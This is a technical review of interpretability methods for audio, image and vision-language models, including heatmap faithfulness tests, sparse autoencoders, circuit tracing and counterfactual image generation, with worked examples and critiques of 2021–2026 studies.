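Engineers often use heatmaps to find out which frequencies led a system to report a fault in a machine. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) tested four heatmap methods on this task. Their detector learns from recordings of machines running normally and scores how much a new recording differs from them. The data include 200 test recordings for each of 14 types of machine.

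The researchers divided the range from 0 to 8,000 hertz into five equal bands. For each recording, they averaged the heatmap's values in each band, then set one band at a time to zero and measured the change in the anomaly score. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

Here d is the difference between a band's two ranks and n is the number of bands. If the heatmap puts the bands in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the removal test gives 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, bands 2 and 3 each differ by one rank, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

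| Heatmap method | Average correlation with the removal test |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 |

Occlusion hides small patches of the spectrogram and records how the output changes. The removal test does almost the same with larger areas, which favours occlusion, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison among the other three methods is fairer. Grad-CAM's average also combines very different scores for different machines, from 0.922 for a toy car to −0.253 for a toy train. On the toy train, its map tended to highlight the bands that mattered less.

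The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers removed each band. One passage says they retrained the detector without it, while another describes only blanking it in the test recording. If they retrained the detector, the results have the same limitation as ROAR's, because they apply to the retrained detector, not the original.

Buck and colleagues also measured how well the detector worked without each band, using a score on which 50 per cent is chance. On one set of machines, removing the lowest band cut the score from 73.5 to 63.0 per cent, while removing the highest raised it to 76.8. On the other set, removing the highest band lowered the score from 72 to 69 per cent. A band that is important for one machine may therefore be mostly noise for another, so engineers should repeat the test on their own machines.

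### Different heatmaps, same label

Someone may also tamper with a recording to change its explanation. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, studied this with 100 recordings and three detectors of AI-generated songs. They made small changes to the recordings that substantially altered the heatmaps from Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation without changing the detectors' labels.

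The Audio Spectrogram Transformer was the easiest detector to affect, and SpecTTTra, also a transformer, was the most resistant. Dense rock and electronic music were easier to alter than quiet recordings with many silences. Most of the altered recordings scored fairly high on automatic measures of sound quality, but no people listened to them, so it is uncertain whether the changes were inaudible.

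The experiment doesn't show that heatmaps change this much by accident, and it didn't include L-MAC or similar methods. Its result matters when the person who supplies a recording has a reason to mislead the auditor. A heatmap that points to a suspicious passage, or away from one, is then not enough evidence on its own. Removing the passage and running the detector again is a more direct check.

### Choosing sound, a picture or both

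Sound works better than pictures when several sources overlap and the user wants to know which one affected the model's output. It also suits people who know the sounds but can't read spectrograms, such as birdwatchers or guards. However, a clip doesn't show the exact time or frequency of the evidence, and it has to be played in real time. An engineer comparing a hundred recordings of a fan will work faster with pictures. Pictures are also necessary when the evidence is too quiet, too short or too high-pitched to hear.

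For an important decision, it is best to provide both the audio and its spectrogram, with a marker moving across the spectrogram as the clip plays. Suppose a clip contains a bark and a 50-hertz hum from the power supply. Laptop speakers barely reproduce such a low note, so a listener would notice only the bark, but the hum would be visible in the spectrogram.

The listener should also get the sound that the mask left out, along with the classifier's score for each part. If "dog" scores 0.85 for the whole recording, 0.80 for the clip and 0.10 for the remainder, the clip probably contains most of the evidence. If the remainder scores 0.75, it also contains enough evidence for the label. If the clip scores only 0.30, it doesn't explain the label well, however clear the barking sounds. The recording, clip and remainder should all play at their original volume, because amplifying a faint clip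 can make leftover traces seem important.

It also helps to ask listeners what they hear before telling them the label. Someone who already knows the label is "dog" may listen for a bark and ignore the hum.

A classifier may rely on the same irrelevant sound throughout a class, which a single clip can't reveal. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a way to search for such shortcuts without listening to every recording. The system silences all but the most important moments, and six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model condenses each audio-language model's descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five recurring concepts, and the researchers check whether the results agree across the six. The audio-language models may mishear a clip or describe the gaps that the silencing creates. If "electrical hum"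 keeps appearing for "dog", the next step is to add the hum to other recordings and see whether the classifier starts labelling them "dog".

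## Finding and naming the features inside image and audio models

A heatmap that highlights a robin's breast doesn't show whether the model responded to its colour, texture or outline, and a highlighted clip of a barking dog doesn't show whether it responded to pitch or rhythm. To find out, researchers study the model's internal activity, meaning the vectors it computes between the input and the output.

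### Testing for a concept chosen in advance

An early method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), starts with a concept that a person supplies. To test whether a zebra classifier uses stripes, the tester collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, runs them all through the model and records the activity in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction v that leads from the random pictures towards the striped ones stands for the concept. For each zebra photograph x, the tester computes

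S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the layer's activity and h is the part of the model that turns this activity into the zebra score. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "stripes" would raise the score. If that happens for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* notes that concept methods often need examples prepared in advance. TCAV can therefore confirm a suspicion that an image model uses stripes, but it won't reveal that the model uses a watermark nobody thought to test for.

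### Sparse autoencoders

The individual units of a network, its neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use for finding concepts that nobody has listed. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share them. Each feature then has its own direction, which overlaps with others.

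A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, write it as

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the model's activity for one token, and f is a list of feature values, usually several times longer than x. The function σ sets most of these values to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training requires no labels and adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make ‖x − x̂‖² small, so that a few features are enough to rebuild x.

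Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0) for red feathers, (0, 1) for snow and (0.6, 0.8) for a beak. The layer's activity is (3, 4). If the encoder uses the same directions, red feathers score 3, snow scores 4 and the beak scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the highest score, which is the beak's, and the decoder recovers the activity exactly: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The layer's first number is ambiguous on its own because it rises for both red feathers and beaks.

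However, red feathers at 3 and snow at 4 would produce exactly the same activity. The autoencoder reports a beak because its design favours short lists of features. This design assumes that the model represents each input with few features, and a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that it does.

### From a direction to a name

The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. Naming one takes four steps:

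1. Run many inputs through the model and collect those that activate the feature most.
2. Describe what they have in common.
3. Test the description on new inputs, including some that don't fit it.
4. Change the feature's value inside the model and check whether the output changes as the name predicts.

The later steps are needed because the top inputs usually have several things in common. If they all show robins in snow, both "red breast" and "bird in winter" fit the feature. Testing it on a robin on a lawn and a sparrow in snow would help distinguish between the two names.

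Features are easier to describe when the model works on text. If a feature is active on the word "Paris", a person can read the word and its neighbours. A patch of an image has no word attached, and its token may contain context from elsewhere in the picture, so whatever activated the feature may lie outside the patch. Images also tend to supply fewer useful examples per token. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, point out that a paragraph of a few hundred tokens can supply hundreds of useful examples, while all 256 tokens of a typical image may be no more informative than one word.

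With sound, the difficulty is that one token is too short to recognise. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D* (short for Audio Retrieve and Describe), therefore select whole clips using the score

r = μ × c

where μ is the feature's average activity over the clip and c is the share of tokens on which it is active. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on one of a clip's ten tokens and zero on the rest. The average is 1 and the share is 0.1, so r = 0.1. In another clip, the feature has a value of 0.9 on all ten tokens, which gives r = 0.9. The average alone would have ranked the first clip higher, although most of it has nothing to do with the feature. The score works less well for brief events. For a feature that responds to a click, it favours clips full of clicking, which someone might describe as typing.

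*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* shows how to test neurons' names on new sounds. The study examined the last 32 neurons of two small classifiers, one for music genres and one for instruments. It converted acoustic measurements into tags such as "soft" and "melodic", and a program searched for tags that fitted the sounds that activated a neuron strongly but not those that activated it weakly. A name passed if at least half of the new sounds that matched it strongly activated the neuron. Because a neuron that is active on nearly every sound would also pass, a statistical test then compared the neuron's activity on matching sounds with its activity on the others. Several neurons passed, and the statistical test supported most of their names.

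These checks don't show whether a neuron influences the label. This is also an easy case, because the tags came from the same measurements the classifiers received. A network that takes a spectrogram as input may have features that no such tag describes.

### Features in two speech models

Aparin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of small versions of Whisper and HuBERT, a speech model that learns by predicting masked stretches of recordings. They used about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds for training. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active at a time.

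Some individual features matched labeled sounds. One in HuBERT's fourth layer detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Others responded to laughter, sighs or sneezes. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

To name features automatically, the researchers joined the moments when a feature was active into two-second clips. A captioning model described the clips, and GPT-4o mini combined the descriptions into names such as "birds chirping" and "guitar playing". But a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" was named "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had learned mainly from music and everyday sounds and missed phonetic detail. The name may well describe the clips accurately, but it is far too broad. Testing it on new speech would show this, since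 the feature would be inactive most of the time.

Phoneme labels suit speech better. The researchers aligned recordings with their transcripts and gave a feature a phoneme's label if that phoneme was being spoken more than half the time the feature was active. At least one active feature had the correct label 92 per cent of the time in Whisper's last layer and 89 per cent of the time in HuBERT's. This test is lenient because dozens of features are active at once and only one needs the correct label.

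Aparin and colleagues also checked whether a second training run, with a different random start, finds the same features. They counted two features as the same if the moments at which both were active made up more than half of the moments at which either was. The paper's summary says that over 50 per cent of features are consistent, but its detailed results for HuBERT vary widely:

| HuBERT layer | Features found again, speech | Features found again, everyday sounds |
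|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% |

Features that are never active on the test recordings can't match, which lowers these figures. Even so, a named feature from an early layer could easily be a product of one training run. Anyone who wants to rely on such a feature should first train a second autoencoder and check whether the feature appears there too.

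A single feature may also hold only a small part of what the model represents about a sound. To erase the letter "A" from recordings of spoken letters, the researchers had to remove 1,152 features, or 19 per cent of the total. The other vowels remained recognisable until the researchers had removed more than 27 per cent, so the features do separate the vowels to some extent.

Whisper is known to sometimes detect speech in recordings that contain none. To intervene on this fault, the researchers shifted the 100 features most closely linked to it. The share of non-speech recordings that Whisper classed as speech fell from 37 to 12 per cent, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. Tripling the shift raised the word error rate to 98.4 per cent. The experiment shows that these features jointly affect the output, but it doesn't test whether their names are accurate,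 because the researchers selected them for their link to the error.

### Features in an audio-language model

Faisal and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model with 7 billion parameters, using about 118,000 clips. They used CLAP, a sound-and-text model, to judge how alike the clips were, and kept the 5,000 features whose highest-scoring clips were most alike compared with their lowest-scoring ones. An audio-language model then captioned the top four clips for each feature, and a language model summarised what the captions had in common.

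To evaluate the names, the researchers compared them with the labels of a large sound collection and counted a match only if the CLAP similarity score was above 0.7. The full method reached an F1 score of 0.60. Selecting clips by average activity alone gave 0.42, selecting them by the share of active tokens gave 0.45, and using the model's raw neurons gave 0.08. CLAP had also helped choose the features, so its ratings aren't an independent check. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which settings produced the best result, so the score for the recommended settings may be 0.55.

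Experts rated the names of 50 features 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for the names of raw neurons. But for each feature, they listened to its most representative clips, the same ones used to name it. Their ratings therefore show that the names fit those clips, but not that the features respond to the same property in new recordings.

The intervention is more convincing because, unlike in the Whisper experiment, the features' names predicted how the output would change. Faisal and colleagues chose features whose names suggested an emotion or a speaker's sex and set them to fixed values. The model's answer changed to the intended category in 47 to 75 per cent of samples, depending on the category, compared with 4 to 13 per cent for raw neurons.

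### Comparing image tokens with words

A vision-language model processes image tokens and words in the same layers, so researchers can describe an image token without training an autoencoder. They look for the words whose vectors are most similar to the token's vector.

The logit lens does this with the model's output matrix. Normally, the language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix W, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score for coming next. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector h from any layer:

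scores = hW

The highest-scoring words are then used as the description. Another method, EmbeddingLens, compares h with the vectors that represent words at the model's input. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with words in context, which are often more informative than words alone. They ran nearly 3 million short descriptions of picture regions through the language model and stored the words' vectors at eight layers, with up to 20 examples per vocabulary item in each layer. They then found the stored vectors closest to each image token. For a patch of a clock tower, one of the closest was the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

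The researchers tested 15 vision-language models. For nine of them, they paired each of three language models with each of three image encoders and trained only the projector between the two. The other six were existing models. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five best matches for a token was related to the picture.

| Method | What it compares image tokens with | Tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
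| Logit lens | Output scores for each word | 24% |
| EmbeddingLens | Word vectors at the model's entrance | 32% |
| LatentLens | Words in context, from several layers | 68% |

The tokens are the same in all three rows. The logit lens does worse partly because its matrix is used to predict the next word. For an image containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", which is a likely next word but a poor description of the patch.

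EmbeddingLens compares image tokens only with the word vectors at the language model's input. Those vectors carry no context, but an image token already has some from the encoder. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens entering the language model were usually closest to word vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. Someone using EmbeddingLens could therefore wrongly conclude that the tokens had no readable content.

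How similarity is measured also matters. On two of the larger existing models, LatentLens originally rated only 33 to 35 per cent of tokens interpretable. In a November 2026 update, the researchers traced the low results to what they call hub neighbours, a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each number in the vectors by its usual average and spread removed the hubs. The share of interpretable tokens then stayed at roughly 50 to 80 per cent across the layers of the affected models.

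### What the GPT-5 judge can support

Krojer and colleagues checked GPT-5 against their own judgements in 1,020 cases. The two agreed in 84.4 per cent of them. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Here p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement expected by chance. The reported κ of 0.68 implies a q of about 0.51, since (0.844 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.68. GPT-5 therefore disagreed with the researchers in about 16% of cases, about a third of the roughly 49% expected by chance.

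The judge is accurate enough to support the large gap between LatentLens and the older methods. If its errors were random and equally common for all three methods, they would narrow the gap, not create it. Small differences are less certain, such as the one between 72 per cent interpretable tokens with the full collection of phrases and 67 per cent with a hundredth of it. A single verdict is also not reliable enough to explain an important decision about one image.

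"Interpretable" is also defined broadly here. Only one word out of five has to be related, and it may describe a mood or something elsewhere in the picture. Across ten of the models, 65 per cent of the interpretations named something visible in the patch, 19 per cent were abstract and 16 per cent referred to another part of the image.

Two further experiments help in interpreting GPT-5's judgements. When the researchers had barely begun training a projector, GPT-5 accepted only 12 per cent of tokens, so it doesn't accept tokens indiscriminately. But when they trained a projector only to help answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, GPT-5 still accepted about 38 per cent, and the accepted words were generic ones such as "upper" and "background". A high percentage should therefore be reported with a sample of the accepted words.

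Krojer and colleagues did not study whether these interpretations affect the model's answers. For example, a token that resembles "clocks" may not affect the answer to a question about the tower's colour.

### Tracing a circuit in Gemma 3

A circuit is a simplified map of the internal steps that lead from an input to an output. Yang and colleagues traced circuits in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which has 34 language-model layers. Besides attention, each layer contains a small network called an MLP, which processes every token separately. The researchers trained a transcoder to imitate each MLP:

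z = TopK(ReLU(W₁x + b₁))
T(x) = W₂z + b₂
e = MLP(x) − T(x)

The equations resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe a step of the computation. TopK keeps the 48 largest values in z, and e is the part of the real output that the transcoder misses. Yang and colleagues trained the transcoders on 144,000 text passages and 216,000 images with text. These transcoders had a lower reconstruction error in every layer than ones trained only on text, although each set was tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

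To trace one answer, the researchers hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at the values they had for that input. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is then

A = a × w

where a is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection. Suppose a "hand" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "five" feature, while a counting feature has an activity of 1 and a connection of 0.3. The hand contributes 2 and the counting feature 0.3, and all such contributions add up to the input of "five". People then group features with similar roles and name the groups.

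In one case, the model received a picture of a hand with six fingers and the text "The number of fingers in the image is". It answered 5, and it scored 6 no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. Yang and colleagues found a direct path from the image tokens, through features that linked the look of a hand with the number five, to the answer. They found no feature for six objects in this circuit, although they had seen features for groups of three objects elsewhere. The model seems to have given the usual number of fingers without counting.

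The cause of this error is less clear. The main text says that features for six were suppressed while those for hands dominated. The appendix says the researchers could not find a feature for six, and suggests that the image encoder may have failed to pass on the extra finger or that the language model may not have used that information. These explanations call for repairs to different parts of the system. Training a simple classifier to tell five fingers from six using only the encoder's tokens could help separate them. If the classifier failed on new pictures, the encoder would be the more likely source of the error.

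### How strong is the evidence for the circuits?

Yang and colleagues tested another circuit by intervening in it. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", then suppressed the features for Mars's appearance and switched on features from a circuit for Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth. This supports the names of those features, because the names determined both which features to edit and what result to expect.

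But the researchers ran their interventions on a replacement model, in which transcoders replaced the MLPs. Small errors can build up over 34 layers, and features that control the replacement may have less influence in Gemma itself. They also judged the changes by inspection and gave no success rate over many images. A stronger test would repeat the edit on the original model and compare it with edits to random features of similar strength.

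The names depend on human judgement too. Experts who label a circuit know what the picture shows and what the model answered, so they may read a sensible story into ambiguous features. To interpret the circuit for a picture of a sea otter, the researchers added 30 sea otter pictures to their general collection. This made the features easier to name, but a feature for wet fur could then look like one for sea otters. Pictures of wet dogs would help to tell the two apart.

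The experts used attention rollout to see which part of an image a feature responded to. The method makes simplifying assumptions, and they applied it only to the image encoder. Yang and colleagues say that the resulting maps sometimes missed the relevant regions. A wrong map could lead an expert to name a feature after the wrong object.

They also report many near-duplicate visual features, possibly because each transcoder covers only one layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) examines transcoders that span several layers of an image model.

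In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) intervened directly in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, without using a replacement model. They made 100 pairs of pictures of black dots, where the two pictures in each pair had the same layout but different numbers of dots. While the model processed one picture, they replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the other picture and checked whether the answer changed to the other picture's number.

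Before layer 15, replacing the image tokens usually changed the answer. After that, the image tokens had much less influence and the last token of the prompt had more, peaking at layer 23. The number therefore appears to move from the image tokens to the end of the prompt between layers 15 and 22. The logit lens results were consistent with this, as the correct number was among the ten highest-scoring words from about layer 19 and ranked first by layers 27 and 28.

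This is firmer evidence about Qwen2.5-VL than the edited transcoders provide about Gemma, because it comes from the model's own computation. It is also less detailed, since replacing whole vectors shows where the number is, but not which features represent it or how the model counted. The test images were dots on a white background, so the model may count fingers differently.

### Circuits in vision transformers

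Circuits can also consist of connections between a model's existing parts, without any named features. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) search for such circuits in image classifiers with a method called Vi-CD. For each class, they take 128 photographs and make a copy of each in which a generative model has painted over the object but kept the background. Then, one connection at a time between attention heads and MLPs, they replace the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the altered one. If the score for the correct class barely changes, they leave that connection out of the circuit.

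In the vision transformer ViT-B, the circuits kept fewer than 10 per cent of the connections and still recognised their own class almost perfectly. The best rival method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

However, the other 90 per cent of connections still carry signals from the altered photograph, which shows the same background. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, the search discards the connections that carry the snow signal, because the snow is in both versions and swapping one signal for the other makes no difference. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design to focus on the object, but it would hide the evidence that an auditor looking for shortcuts needs. Painting over the snow instead of the wolf would reveal more of that evidence.

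The circuits aren't unique either. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different photographs of the same class, the circuits they found had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 would score 80/120, or about 0.67. They think the model has several partly overlapping ways of recognising a class. If so, a diagram of one circuit shows only one way the model can recognise the class, and disabling that circuit may not stop the model from recognising it.

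Their best evidence comes from an attack on OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. Writing a misleading word on a picture made the model choose that word in 39.1 per cent of cases. The researchers found circuits for this error and removed the misleading signal from them, which cut the figure to 2.8 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Doing the same to random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so the result depended on the connections the researchers found.

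*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability with a method that can be added to any circuit search. The method repeats the search on 1,000 random selections of the example images. For image models, each selection leaves out about 60 per cent of the examples, and a component enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than 95 per cent of the searches. With these settings, the method guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence that adding, removing or swapping any one example will not change the decision to include a component.

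The method was tested on several models, including a vision transformer, but the main image results are for ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The certified circuits correctly classified 95 per cent of ImageNet pictures from their own classes, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits, and were about half the size.

A stable circuit can still misrepresent the model. For the class "digital watch", the method dropped neurons that responded mostly to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard hands and wrists as spurious clues, but if the original network uses them to recognise watches, an explanation of the network should include those neurons.

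The accuracy figures point to the same problem. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the full network was right 7 per cent of the time, while the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. A circuit that classifies a picture correctly also can't explain why the network gets it wrong. To find out whether a circuit reflects the network, a tester should also run it on pictures of other classes and check whether it makes the same mistakes as the network.

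## Explaining with generated images and sounds

To name an internal feature, researchers usually search existing images or recordings for the ones that activate it most. They can also generate a new image or sound that strongly activates it. For the loan model, this would only produce another row of four numbers, but a generated image or sound can show a texture, colour or accent that nobody had thought to list.

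### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is a search for the image x that activates one part of a network as strongly as possible:

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, such as a neuron, a filter or the score for a class. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a natural one, and λ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step, the software uses the gradient to change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

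Without the penalty, the result is usually still noise. Suppose a clear picture of an ear raises a unit's activation by 5, while a faint pattern raises it by 0.001 for every pixel it covers. Over 50,176 pixels, the pattern adds about 50, so the search produces the pattern instead of the ear. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that natural images consist mostly of gradual changes, whereas networks also respond to fine patterns that people can't recognise.

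*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes several ways to constrain the search. Some methods blur the image at each step or use a generator trained on photographs. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly, which favours patterns that survive such changes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses random transformations to visualise concept directions like those in TCAV. The resulting images show exaggerated features related to concepts such as "cat" and "pool table", but can be hard to interpret.

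Even a successful visualisation may be unlike anything the network normally receives. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity. The optimised image activated the modelled face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

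### How feature visualisations can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations had nothing to do with how they processed photographs. They started with one unit, F, that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation in progress. In simplified form, a new unit A then computes

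A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large constant, say 100. For a photograph of a feather, suppose F is 8, D is 1 and E is 1. The first term is zero and the second is 8, so A behaves like the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, which removes the second term and leaves A equal to D. The search therefore produces a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the visualisations of every unit in the last layer of the image classifier Inception-V1. They could swap the visualisations between units or make them show the Mona Lisa, while accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a second network, they added units that stayed inactive unless the activation exceeded the level any photograph produced. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy didn't change. A company could use such tricks to mislead an outside auditor.

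Most developers have no reason to do this, so it matters more whether visualisations of ordinary networks are reliable. Geirhos and colleagues compared how visualisations and photographs activated each layer of an unmodified Inception-V1. On their scale, 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.6, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.2, and a cat photograph and a cat visualisation at 0.3, the visualisation's score is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25.

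The scores were close to zero in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, because a visualisation can have unusual fine detail and still show the right object. But the mismatch continued into layers that respond to object parts, where a good picture of a cat should resemble other pictures of cats. The test covered one network and one visualisation method.

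They also proved a more general limit. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, someone who guesses 5 for every image is never wrong by more than 5. For neural networks in general, knowing which images produce the highest and lowest activation can't guarantee a smaller maximum error on other images. This is a worst-case result, so a visualisation may still be informative about a particular network, but we can't tell whether it is from the picture alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, such as real images.

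Later work has mainly made the images easier to read and extended the method to new models. *VITAL* (2025) moves the image's internal statistics closer to those of real photographs. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside image generators, starting from a picture in which the feature has already been strengthened. Neither change removes the theoretical limit, which applies to any image chosen only because it maximises an activation. Starting from a recognisable picture also creates a new uncertainty, because an object in the final image, such as a cat, may be left over from the first picture.

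### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image starts from a real input and shows a change that would alter the model's decision. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search as

minimise d(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the altered one and d is the distance between them. The score f is positive while the model keeps its current label and negative once the decision has flipped. The set M contains the realistic images.

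Suppose the bird-watching app gives a robin a score of +2. Adding faint noise lowers the score to −1 at a distance of 0.1, but makes the picture unrealistic. A slightly paler breast, at a distance of 1, only lowers the score to +0.8. A brown breast gives −0.5 at a distance of 3, and a photograph of a sparrow gives −4 at a distance of 40. The brown breast is the answer because it is the smallest realistic change that flips the label.

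The smallest change isn't always the clearest. Bender and colleagues give the example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". A faint mixture of unrelated changes might be enough to flip the label, but a distinct change to the mouth alone would be easier to understand.

### StylEx and the eyeliner

One way to keep the altered images realistic is to use a GAN (generative adversarial network). It consists of a generator that makes images and a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. An ordinary GAN may leave out a subtle sign of disease, because an image can look realistic without it. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which trains the generator to reproduce real images and adds the penalty

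D_KL[ C(x′) ‖ C(x) ]

where C gives the classifier's probabilities, x is the real image and x′ is the generated copy. If the classifier gives "disease" a probability of 0.8 for the original and 0.5 for the copy, the penalty is 0.22. It is zero when the probabilities match, which encourages the generator to preserve whatever the classifier responds to.

The generator has many internal settings, and each tends to control a visible property. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) raised and lowered these settings one at a time and recorded the effect on a classifier. They looked for settings that often changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15 and discarded those that changed it in opposite directions. They then showed the altered images to a panel that included doctors, engineers and social scientists.

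One of their eight classifiers predicts low haemoglobin from a photograph of the outside of the eye. When StylEx made the blood vessels on the white of the eye less prominent, the classifier's prediction of low haemoglobin rose, which the panel considered consistent with known biology. Thicker, darker eyeliner raised both this prediction and the classifier's prediction that the person was female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex and age, and said this would need correcting before anyone used such a model.

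A heatmap could have marked the edge of the eyelid, but it wouldn't have distinguished eyeliner from pale tissue there. The experts still had to interpret the generated pictures, and they couldn't make sense of every attribute. The paper describes one chest X-ray attribute inconsistently, linking "abnormal" to over-exposure in the results and to under-exposure elsewhere.

### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

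A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used one to alter photographs of the retina. They added noise to a photograph, stopping halfway through the model's 1,000 noise steps so that some of the original remained. As the model removed the noise, they adjusted each step using the classifier's gradient, which pushed the image towards the target label, and a distance term, which pulled it back towards the original.

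The weight of the distance term affects what the viewer sees. At 0.7, healthy retinas acquired only a few small signs of diabetic eye disease. At 0.2, the signs were larger and brighter, but the blood vessels changed too. The disease can appear without the vessels moving, so some of those changes had little to do with the diagnosis.

The ordinary classifier's gradients were often too weak to add visible signs of disease. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, trained to resist small misleading changes, and kept its gradients within a set angle of the ordinary classifier's. This improved the images, but they also partly reflect the second classifier.

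In a test with ten ophthalmologists and AI researchers, participants shown one generated retina image and two real ones identified the generated one 36.3 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded real images correctly 81 per cent of the time and generated ones 78 per cent, though the generated images were limited to those that had looked convincing in the first test. Both results support using the images to teach doctors what the disease looks like, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the classifier relies on the same signs.

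### The generator's habits

A generator learns which features usually appear together. In the eye photographs, heavy eyeliner may often appear with mascara and younger skin, so a setting that thickens the eyeliner could also lengthen the lashes and smooth the eyelid. The panel would probably notice the eyeliner first, even if the classifier was responding to the skin. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns more generally that counterfactuals made with pretrained decoders can diverge from the input image.

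The retina study gives some evidence that this happens. Guided only by the ordinary classifier, the diffusion model added hardly any signs of disease to healthy retinas but still removed them from diseased ones. Some of that removal may have come from the diffusion model's tendency to smooth images. Repeating the edit with no classifier, or with one whose weights are random, is a useful control. Changes that still appear can't be attributed to the trained classifier.

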